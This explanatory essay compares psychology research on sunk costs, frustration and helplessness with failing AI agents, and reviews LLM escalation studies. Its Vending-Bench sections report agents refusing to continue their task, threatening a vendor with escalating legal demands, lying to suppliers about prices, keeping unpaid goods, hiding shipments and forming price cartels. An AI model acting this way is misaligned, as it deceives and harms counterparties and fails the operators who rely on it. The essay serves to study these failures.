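# Human research on sunk costs, frustration and helplessness applied to failing AI agents

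## What happens when a language-model agent breaks down?

AI agents, which use a language model to work through long tasks with little supervision, sometimes react to repeated failure in ways that look human. They threaten the people they deal with, break rules, repeat one useless step hundreds of times, or stop working and write in a despairing tone. Psychologists have studied how people and animals behave when their efforts fail for most of a century, and observers now describe these episodes with terms from psychology, chiefly sunk cost, frustration and helplessness. The comparison has some basis, since language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but it is easy to get wrong because similar reactions to failure can have quite different causes.

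### How an agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads its task, chooses an action such as sending an email or running some code, receives the result, and chooses again, often for thousands of rounds. Because the model produces only text, the software around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out the action and returns the result.

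The harness also decides what record of earlier steps the model sees. The model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text it is given, including the agent's own earlier messages. In most setups, the model's only other memory of the run is any notes the agent has saved and can look up. After forty failures, the agent therefore chooses its next action by continuing a text full of failures, or one that starts partway through them if the harness has dropped the early ones.

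Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text, including novels, forum arguments, legal letters and computer code. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in the style in which it began. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a particular character, typically by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the behaviour the developers want. A model that runs an agent has therefore been trained on many descriptions of failing businesses and angry customers, and then on how an assistant should behave.

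### The vending-machine failures of 2025

In a breakdown, a failing agent abandons its task for repetition, distressed language, threats, rule-breaking or other drastic acts. Some of the most detailed early records of breakdowns come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. For its paper *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company put nine language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with five runs per model. The agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day for the location. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine full, and it delegated physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine, to a sub-agent. Each of these tasks is easy, but the length of a run made the job difficult. A run could use more than 20 million tokens, of which the harness kept at most 30,000 in context. Whenever the agent replied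 without using a tool, the harness sent it an automatic message to continue its mission.

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average and out-earned the one person who tried the simulation. But every model had runs that went wrong, usually because of the same small mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. When that date came, it acted as if the goods had arrived, although they could still come later that day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent returned an error because the storage was empty. A person would have waited or checked again that evening.

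In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent responded to this error by declaring a complete system failure and preparing to close the business. The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent then sent an emergency email to "All Departments" about unauthorized charges after the "official" end of operations, and about fifty messages later tried to report an automated financial crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. When the harness prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

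After that, its output no longer resembled email. It wrote a mock entry in a federal crime database that cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack", which together make up the $500 the run started with. It then wrote a notice in the name of the universe that the business was physically non-existent, followed by a bracketed description of its own silence. The last message of the run is empty. Each message treated the one before it as settled. The agent had only announced a closure, but everything it wrote afterwards assumed the closure had happened, and it therefore treated a routine $2 fee as theft.

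Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, broke down differently from the same starting point. A simulated vendor named Adrian Everett had shipped its order, but Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the goods arrived. A second check would have settled the matter. Instead, Haiku wrote to Everett every day as though he had kept the money and sent nothing. Its early notices gave him 30 days before legal action, and the deadlines shrank until one email gave him one second. That email demanded $30,926.50: $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of location fees, and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. Later Haiku told its sub-agent to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention", including a small-claims filing and a press release. By the time its chronology of the dispute reached 124 days, it was claiming $54,520.50 in damages.

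Other models failed less dramatically. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. In a second Sonnet run, the agent had not worked out how to stock the machine, but it blamed poor sales on the location and began applying for permits for a new one.

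Gemini 2.0 Flash was unusual because it recovered. It declared that the business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. At one point it asked for any task, even cat videos, to save it from "existential dread". It then began narrating itself in the third person as a character in a story. The character noticed the date on an old email and realized that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. The agent asked for a restock and made some sales. Whatever its despairing messages reflected, they did not stop it from solving the problem once it noticed when the goods had arrived.

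Running out of memory does not seem to explain why these agents broke down. For each of nine models, *Vending-Bench* compared the average day on which the context filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. The correlation between the two dates was 0.167, close to zero. Sonnet's context was full by day 51, but its sales lasted until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its context filled up.

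That number cannot rule out much by itself, because it rests on nine data points, each an average over a handful of runs. Stronger evidence is that some models failed long after the limit and others long before it. Length may still do some harm, since GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did worse when the researchers gave it a larger memory. The test also covers only the amount of text in the context, not its content. A context that consists largely of the agent's own ultimatums could matter a good deal at any length.

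### What newer models do in the same test

All of these models are old. Both Claude models date from 2024, and Andon Labs now lists the original test as deprecated and has replaced it with *Vending-Bench 2*. The new test is harder because suppliers may try to exploit the agent or go out of business, deliveries can run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. It also gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders. A run lasts one simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. As of September 2026, the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, started with the same $500 and finished the year with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs found that the best performers keep using their tools at a steady rate through the whole year.

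The newer models have a different problem. For *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs ran three new models six times each, and all three made money and deceived their suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run it paid $1.35 a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

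Similar reports appeared throughout 2026. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 misbehaved less and earned less. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8's successor, Claude Fable 5, called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but proposed it later in the same run. In another set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These samples are small, and a high score does not require misconduct, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied.

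This behaviour may well be more worrying than Haiku's, but it is a different phenomenon, because an invented quote gets the agent a lower price. Haiku gained nothing from its threats, since the vendor had already done what Haiku was demanding. Research on how people react to failure is of little help in explaining an agent that cheats while its balance is rising.

The newer results don't show that collapse has gone away. Andon Labs publishes averages and selected examples, and some of the averages are poor. Grok 4.3 ended the year with an average of $35, far less than it began with, and we can't tell from that figure whether the agent fell into a loop, gave up or just bought badly. The newer test also provides better planning tools, which may account for some of the improvement, and it covers only one task, running a vending machine. Still, the 2025 traces are evidence about particular models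 in a particular harness, and they are out of date as a picture of what agents do now.

### Three theories of failure and three levels of comparison

Three lines of research on people and animals are relevant to breakdowns like Sonnet's and Haiku's. The first concerns sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. People often put more resources into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

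The second line of research began in 1939 with the frustration-aggression hypothesis, which holds that being blocked from a goal produces an urge to be aggressive. Psychologists have argued ever since about how consistently this happens and when people act on the urge.

Learned helplessness is the failure to escape or solve a controllable problem after experiencing uncontrollable outcomes. In the classic demonstration, some dogs that had received electric shocks they could not stop later sat through shocks they could have escaped.

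These theories predict different reactions to failure. People caught in a sunk cost persist, frustrated people attack, and helpless people give up. Something like each reaction appeared in the vending-machine runs, each time after a delivery came a few hours later than the agent had assumed. Haiku showed two of them, writing to the same vendor day after day and threatening him more each time. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and then resumed. Because there is a theory for each reaction, one of them will fit nearly every breakdown after the fact, and the fit tells us very little. A theory is useful only if it predicts in advance which reaction will follow from which circumstances.

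A comparison between an agent and a person can hold at three levels. The lowest is outward behaviour. Haiku's emails read like those of a furious customer, and anyone can confirm this by reading them.

The second level of comparison is the conditions that produce the behaviour. The comparison holds at this level if the circumstances that make people more aggressive, persistent or passive do the same to agents, and if removing those circumstances has the same effect on both. Similar behaviour does not guarantee this. A dog may lie still because earlier shocks taught it that nothing it does will help, or because it has hurt its leg, and an observer who sees only the stillness cannot tell which. Finding out takes an experiment with two groups that differ only in the suspected condition.

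*Vending-Bench* was not designed to test whether pressure causes breakdowns, and its failing runs have no matched runs in which the delivery arrived on time. The closest test is a set of trials in which the researchers varied GPT-4o mini's daily fee. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100, as one would expect when the agent pays more and has the same money. Setting it to zero removed the steady loss, but sales did not rise, as they should have if that loss had been pushing the agent off course. The agent seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day. But the trials used one weak model with five runs per setting, and the researchers counted units sold, which doesn't measure threats or despair. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that pressure caused the failures.

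The third level is the cause, meaning whatever in the person or the agent makes the conditions produce the behaviour. Matching conditions would not show that the causes match either. If agents escalated in exactly the situations in which people do, something in the agent might play the role that a wish to justify an earlier decision plays in a person. Alternatively, the training text might be full of people escalating in those situations, and the model might be continuing the pattern. Both explanations predict the same pattern of escalation, but they differ on how agents would respond to an intervention. A remedy that works by relieving a person of the need to justify a decision could not work that way on an agent that never had such a need.

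## Why do people persist with a failing course of action?

Experimenters first explained escalation in people as a wish to justify an earlier decision. They have since proposed several other explanations, and they still disagree about which are right and how often persisting is a mistake.

In standard economics, a course of action is failing when finishing it will cost more than it will still bring in. Suppose that finishing a project costs 3 and the finished project pays 4. Finishing leaves the owner 1 better off than stopping, whether she has already spent nothing or 100. If the payoff falls to 2, finishing leaves her 1 worse off, so she should stop however much she has spent. If she has spent 10, she ends up 11 down by finishing and 10 down by stopping. She has spent the 10 either way, so it cancels out of the comparison.

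### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students role-played investing a company's money. The company had two divisions, Consumer and Industrial, and each student chose one to receive $10 million. Staw then showed the student five years of financial results. In one version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the other, Staw switched the labels on the same figures, so the student's choice had turned out badly.

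The student then divided another $20 million between the divisions. Staw measured commitment by the amount that went to the division chosen first. Other students read that another financial officer had made the first choice, saw the same results and then divided the $20 million.

In Staw's original study, students who had picked a division themselves and watched it fail gave it significantly more money than students who had inherited the same failing choice. When the first investment had gone well, it made no significant difference who had chosen it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) lists Staw's statistics. A larger F value means a clearer difference between groups relative to the scatter within them. Personal responsibility accounted for about 6% of the variation in allocations (F = 14.40). Whether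 the division had succeeded or failed accounted for about 7% (F = 17.93), with failing divisions receiving more. The interaction, which is the extra effect of being responsible for a bad result, accounted for about 2% (F = 5.56).

Staw's explanation is self-justification. People who have caused a loss want to keep believing their decision was sound, and investing more lets them act as if it was. This explanation depends on the interaction, the weakest of the three effects, because people whose choices have gone well have nothing to justify. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) added a more practical reason, which is that people can often recover their losses after a setback by committing more to the same course. This can start a cycle of rising commitment.

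### What happened when others repeated it

Dhanda and colleagues gave Staw's materials to 400 Americans online. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Results of the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
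| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

As in Staw's study, people gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, and the effect was almost as large (0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.49). Unlike in Staw's study, they gave less to a division that had done badly. The interaction between responsibility and results was too small to distinguish from chance. Even people who had chosen a failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

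Dhanda and colleagues count this as partial support for self-justification, which seems generous. The theory predicts that responsibility should matter most after bad results, but here its effect was $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones. A simpler explanation is that people usually pick a division because they think it is the better one, and some go on thinking so, while people who inherit a choice have no such opinion to keep. Staw's design cannot separate this from self-justification, because the students who were responsible for the choice also preferred it. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists preference for the initial decision as a separate cause of escalation.

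Other attempts to replicate Staw's results were less successful. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition that had produced the most escalation, in which participants were responsible for a choice and then heard that it was failing. They found no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funds, and the rest split the money about evenly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry on Staw's paper in a public catalogue of replications, lists two more studies. In one, by Białek and colleagues in 2021, 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. The catalogue classes the other, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, as mixed. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) gives Staw more support. Among its 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, although neither was necessary for it.

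People do seem to favour their own choices over choices they inherit, at least in this exercise. The separate and more surprising claim, that bad news makes people invest more, has held up poorly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the effect of responsibility when decisions have real consequences.

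### Does past spending matter by itself?

Staw varied who had made the first decision, while Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, mainly varied whether anyone had already spent anything. In their best-known question, students imagined running an airline that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling an undetectable plane that was also faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the funds to finish. Another 60 students read about the same competitor, but their airline had not started developing a plane, and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on one. Only 10 (17%) agreed.

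Arkes and Blumer worried that the second group had pictured a cheap, inferior plane, so they raised its price to $10 million for a new group. Again, 10 students said yes and 50 said no. But the situations still differed, because the first group could get a $10 million plane for a final $1 million, while the other groups would have to pay full price, either $1 million or $10 million. Someone who thought only about the future might therefore have had some reason to finish the first plane but no reason to start one of the others.

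The students who had already invested were also more optimistic, putting the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism made people want to continue or people became optimistic after deciding to continue.

Their one experiment with real money took place at a university theatre. The first 60 people to buy a season ticket were randomly charged $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

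This result is weaker than it looks. After Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, each group had fewer than 20 members. The differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price. Oddly, the people who saved $7 also came as often as those who saved $2, even though they had paid much less and so had less money to recoup.

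A question about skiing has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, then found that both trips were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the expensive trip. Arkes and Blumer considered this one of their purest cases, but their own later results weaken it. They put the same question to 181 more students to see whether studying economics would help. It made no difference, but only 61 of these students, about a third, chose the expensive trip. In another version, a radio station offered the student either trip for free, and 44 of 86 still picked the $100 one, though they had spent nothing. Some of them may have assumed that the expensive trip was better, even though the question said they would enjoy the other one more.

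The airline result is therefore the strongest in the set, because the gap is very large and appeared again when Arkes and Blumer reworded the question. It shows that people treat finishing a project quite differently from starting one, but it doesn't show exactly why.

### Four explanations and what they predict

If people persist in order to justify themselves, they should stop caring about past spending when somebody else spent the money. Arkes and Blumer tested this by rewriting the airline question to be about a company called Acme, so that students were only giving an opinion. Of 58 students, 37 (64%) thought Acme should finish its plane, while 2 of 37 (5%) thought it should start one. When students imagined themselves as president, the share who would finish rose to 85%, so personal involvement seemed to add to the effect, but most of the effect occurred without it.

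Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 paid online participants, far more than the earlier studies had. He found that people also change their choices because of costs that someone else has sunk. Someone who didn't make the investment has no decision of their own to defend, so self-justification can explain at most part of the effect.

A second explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied it to a man who has paid $12 for a football ticket and wakes up to a blizzard. Suppose that the pain of losing x dollars equals the square root of x, that sitting through the storm is as bad as losing $4, and that the pleasure of the game is 2. For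 someone with a free ticket, the pleasure of the game exactly offsets the pain of the storm, so he doesn't mind whether he goes. The man who paid feels a pain of about 3.5 if he stays at home. If he goes, his combined loss of $16 causes a pain of 4, but the game offsets 2 of that, so he goes.

Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to certain outcomes. Stopping a failing project makes the loss certain, whereas continuing leaves a chance of avoiding it. If this explains persistence, who made the original decision shouldn't matter, as long as the person deciding now feels the loss. But the theory also implies that people who are behind will be drawn to any gamble that might bring them back to even. Arkes and Blumer cite evidence from a racetrack, where bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. Since those bettors can recover their losses by backing a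 different horse, the theory doesn't explain why people stay with the same project when a different risk offers a better chance of recovery.

Arkes and Blumer argue that people persist because they hate to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine that they had bought a TV dinner for $3 and then an identical one for $5, and had to throw one away. Two students chose to eat the cheaper dinner, 21 chose the expensive one, and 66 had no preference. The dinners were identical and the money was already spent, so neither prospect theory's account of gambles nor a wish to finish a project can explain those 21 choices. The students lost nothing by choosing the expensive dinner, though, so the result shows that people have this preference but not that it harms them.

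In another story, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. Of the students told that the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% bought the press. Only 53% did when the company had just spent that money on a new press of its own, although the competitor's press offered the same proportional improvement. The dislike of waste made people turn down a good offer, so a past payment can lead people to spend less as well as more.

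Scientific American's *Why It's So Hard to Junk Bad Decisions* describes a finding that doesn't fit the waste explanation well. In work published in 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota had rats and mice choose whether to wait for food, while students chose whether to wait for online videos to load. Once they had accepted an offer, the time they had already waited made all three species reluctant to leave. The time they spent deciding whether to accept had no such effect, although it was equally lost and a general dislike of waste should apply to it too.

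The fourth explanation is that people persist more when they are close to finishing. If this is the reason, persistence should depend on how much work remains, and the amount already spent should make no difference once the remaining work is held constant. The airline question cannot test this because the project that had used up the money was also nearly finished. A proper test would compare projects at the same stage that had cost different amounts.

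*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, statistically pooled the results of existing studies. It found more escalation where sunk costs were larger, where the decision-maker was responsible for the first choice or had stated a preference for it, and where the project was closer to completion. Escalation was lower where decision-makers had information about other uses for the money. These findings support parts of every explanation and make it unlikely that any one of them covers all cases.

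The replications suggest some caution about that list, especially about responsibility. Dhanda and colleagues also gave 568 people a different story, in which they had to decide whether to continue a bet on whether a bus would arrive in time. People who imagined making the bet themselves were no more willing to continue than people who imagined taking it over from a friend. Responsibility therefore seems to have a modest effect in some situations and none in others, while the tendency to finish what someone has started does not depend on it.

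### When persistence is reasonable

Ignoring past spending is correct only if the amount spent has no bearing on what will happen next, and often it does have a bearing. In a 2007 argument quoted at length in Gwern's review *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon show that past spending is irrelevant only in the special case of a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that the next step brings success, given that earlier steps have not. Someone rolling a die until it shows a six faces a constant hazard, because the chance is one in six on each roll, however long she has been rolling.

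Most projects are different. Suppose that a key worth $4 is in one of ten drawers, and that opening a drawer costs $1. Finding the key takes 5.5 drawers on average, so the search isn't worth starting. But somebody who has already opened four empty drawers should continue, because finding the key among the remaining six takes 3.5 on average. The $4 she has spent is lost either way, and it matters only because she learned from it which drawers are empty. Someone who saw only that she would refuse to start and refuse to stop could easily accuse her of the sunk cost fallacy, since those answers match the pattern in the airline question.

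Past spending can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a method has an even chance of working, and if it works, each attempt succeeds half the time. An attempt costs $1 and success pays $8. The first attempt has a one in four chance of success, so it is worth $2 on average. After one failure, the method looks less likely to work, so the chance falls to one in six and the next attempt is worth about $1.33. After two failures, the chance is one in ten and the next attempt is worth only 80 cents, so it makes sense to stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily demands to its vending-machine supplier were closer to this case than to the drawers, because each failed demand was evidence that the next would fail too.

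McAfee, Mialon and Mialon give two more reasons to persist. A large loss may show that a project's results vary widely. This makes it more valuable to keep going for a while, because a large gain is also possible and the owner can still quit if it doesn't come. Also, as time passes, a person with limited time has less of it left for a new project to recover its start-up costs, so staying with the old one makes more sense.

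Gwern's review extends the argument to learning, since someone who abandons every project as soon as a better one appears may finish nothing and never find out what any of them was worth. He also points out that decision-makers can gain from a project even when their organization loses by it. British officials privately regarded the supersonic airliner Concorde as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles made it hard for either the British or the French government to withdraw, and the politicians involved had their own interests in continuing. Desai and Chulkov's meta-analysis of theories about overrunning computer-system projects, *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, likewise divides the explanations into a rational and an irrational model.

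The rational argument doesn't justify every case of persistence. The price of a TV dinner gives no information about an identical dinner, and a random discount on a theatre ticket gives none about the plays. But it does show that persistence alone is not evidence of a bias, because an observer also has to know what the person could reasonably expect from continuing.

Gwern describes an experiment that separates past investment from current litter size. In 1991, Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva introduced a male intruder to mother mice with litters of different sizes. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth. Others had raised eight until the researchers removed four a few hours before the test. If past investment mattered, the second group should have defended their remaining pups more fiercely, because they had put in about twice the effort. The two groups defended their pups equally,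 and mothers who still had eight fought harder than either. Gwern concludes from studies like this one that animals do not honour sunk costs, although the later Minnesota results with rats and mice suggest that they do.

Whichever is right about rodents, the mothers in this design had different histories but faced the same future. Few of the experiments on people achieve this. It is easier to arrange with an agent, because an experimenter can change the record of earlier work in the agent's context without changing the remaining task.

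## Do language models persist because of what they have already invested?

Experimenters have tested language models for sunk-cost effects in two ways. Some give the model a story, or vignette, in which it has invested in something that is going badly, and ask what it would do next. Others give an agent working on a task a record of failed steps and observe whether it changes course. In the vignettes, models have mostly moved their money away from the failing option, which is the rational choice in standard economics. Agents working on tasks have more often stayed on a bad path, although the effect is small in most models.

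The first experiments used vignettes. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases that writers on management often discuss. Each of their 30,000 tests paired two questions that differed in one detail. To test for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, they asked what share of a budget a manager should spend on some purpose. In the second version, they first asked whether the manager intended to spend more than, for example, 87%. They found all 30 biases in at least some of the models. That standard is easy to meet with 20 models, and all of those models are now old. Later experimenters used matched pairs to study escalation more closely.

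### Staw's experiment with a model as the investor

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, OpenAI's small 2025 reasoning model. For 2,000 of the trials they copied Staw's design, with the same two divisions and sums of money. In half of these, the model played a financial executive who made both investment decisions. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive who made only the second, after a predecessor had made the first. Staw had his students write their names on every page to reinforce their sense of responsibility. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement.

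The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Results of the first investment | Model made the first choice | Predecessor made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |

The model's allocations depended mostly on whether the division had done well, which accounted for about 89% of their variation, compared with about 7% among Staw's students. When the model had chosen the failing division itself, it never gave that division more than $8 million in 500 trials. It gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited, whereas people in both Staw's study and its large replication gave more to the one they had chosen.

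That reversal is statistically clear but small, at $0.53 million or less than 3% of the budget. The data came from asking one model the same question 500 times, not from asking 500 people, and its answers varied so little that even a tiny gap would be statistically significant. The cause is also uncertain, because only the model that had made the first choice received the warning about its job. That warning may make a model stick more closely to the figures, whoever made the first decision. The results give no sign of self-justification.

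In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to put new money into the same division or to move it to the other one. When the first division had done badly and the vice-president wanted to reinvest, the model supported him in none of 500 trials. The rest of the results are hard to interpret. Barkett and colleagues write that the model supported moving money out of a recovering division in 85.8% of trials but out of a failing one in only 12.6%, which is the opposite of what it did when it allocated the money itself. The percentages may count how often the model favoured the original division. That reading would explain most of the results, but it would also mean that the model favoured a recovering division in only 5.6% of trials when the vice-president favoured it too.

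### A pair of agents and a man with a divorce

Barkett and colleagues then gave the problem to pairs of models that exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. In every trial, the pair was responsible for a first investment that had gone badly. The pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one model was the vice-president and the other could only advise, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two were peers who decided together. The researchers suspect that agents trying to reach a consensus reinforce each other's poor decisions.

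If this holds up, it matters because developers often have several agents work together in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. But the study didn't test one agent working alone under the same conditions. The closest comparison is the lone executive in the copy of Staw's experiment, who never gave the failing division more than 40% of the money.

The published figures also contain an error. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share going to the Consumer division was 0.462 in the hierarchical pairs and 0.992 in the peer pairs, the same digits as the two escalation rates. They give the average over all pairs as 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would have a combined average of about 0.73. It is therefore unclear how much money the pairs put into the failing division, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

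The model's behaviour most resembled human escalation in the last 2,000 trials. It played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years while that division declined and a competing one gained ground. His stock options depended on the declining division, his job and reputation were at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model had to divide $50 million between the divisions and was told to weigh the choice as a leader facing sunk costs and thinking of his legacy. On average it gave the declining division 68.95% of the money, and in 97.45% of trials it gave that division at least 60%.

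This study had no control group. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, which can show that the model leaned towards the declining division but not why. They could have given the same figures to an executive with no history, or removed the pressures one at a time. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the twenty years, the divorce or the stock options caused the lean. The stock options give a selfish executive an ordinary financial reason to keep the division going, which has nothing to do with sunk costs.

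The role may also have determined the answer. Most readers would expect a man in this position to cling to his division, and a model that plays him convincingly will do the same, so its answer may only show how it expects such a character to behave. The answers were also oddly uniform. Their lower quartile and median were both 64.61%, and their upper quartile and maximum were both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the trials produced exactly the first number and at least another quarter exactly the second. The practical warning still applies, because people write detailed roles for agents, and a role like this one might lead a model to waste money it would otherwise have moved elsewhere.

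### Has the model read about the experiment?

A model's training text probably includes accounts of Staw's experiment and the airline question, and much advice to ignore sunk costs. A model could therefore reproduce the human result from memory, or avoid it because it has learned the correct answer. Either way, its response to a familiar experiment may reflect only what it has read.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built a benchmark to detect this. It presents each classic experiment in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the material is either the textbook version or invented with the same structure. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model may be acting out a known finding. If the effect disappears when the material is invented, the model was probably recalling the original.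 Bose also varied the model's persona, giving it either none or a one-sentence description as agreeable or sceptical.

The design worked well on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people working for the experimenter all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of real participants go along with them. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials when the prompt named it. In some of those answers, it stated the correct length and then deferred to the group. With invented strings of symbols in place of lines, the rate was 39.2%. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and the persona valued group harmony, but in only 3.8% when the content was new. The textbook version alone would have suggested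 that both models could be highly conformist.

Bose tested for sunk-cost effects with business stories in which a project was going badly. Some versions mentioned an earlier investment, and Bose measured how much more often the model chose to continue in those versions than in the others. In people, the difference is about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, it was zero in nine of the twelve combinations of label, content and persona. In the other three, it was one, two and three answers out of 160, and two of those differences were in the opposite direction from a sunk-cost effect. The same model had readily conformed when a prompt named Asch's experiment, so a general reluctance to act out human biases cannot explain the result. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

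The main weakness is that the stories leave a model little to decide, because they describe continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. If the model abandons the project every time, with or without an earlier investment, the difference will be zero even if past spending would have influenced it in a closer case. Arkes and Blumer told their students only that a competitor had a better plane and left them to work out what that meant. Their question was harder, so the human figure is not a fair comparison. A better test would make the two options almost equally good, so that even a small effect of past spending could change the answer. Bose also ran the sunk-cost stories on only one model, so the result may not apply to others.

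### Agents that start with a dead end behind them

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, changed the record of an agent's earlier work while keeping its task the same. They generated 200 small fictional worlds, each a set of very short documents that an agent could search and open, so that no model could know the answers in advance. One question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The curator belonged to an observatory's delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation, she left in 1951 to start an organization in the town of Harrowgate, and Cobalt Laboratories began there that year with her as director. Each fact is in a separate document. Another chain of documents starts from the event's organizing committee and leads to Meridian Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

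Xiao and Yu put up to ten steps along the wrong chain into the agent's context before its first search, written as though the agent had already made those searches and received those results. They then told it to continue from where it had left off and answer the question, with a budget of 12 searches and document openings. Some runs started with no history, and others started with ten searches of the same form and almost the same length, but about people and companies unrelated to either chain. Xiao and Yu counted a run as a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the correct chain.

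The neutral history separates two reasons an agent might fail to switch. One is the length of the record, an effect Xiao and Yu call context load, and the other is the failed work itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. Context load therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the content of the dead end for the other 63.5.

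With no history, all nine models in this test switched every time. The table shows how often they switched after each kind of ten-step history.

| Model | After neutral history | After dead-end history | Loss from dead-end content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 points |
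| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
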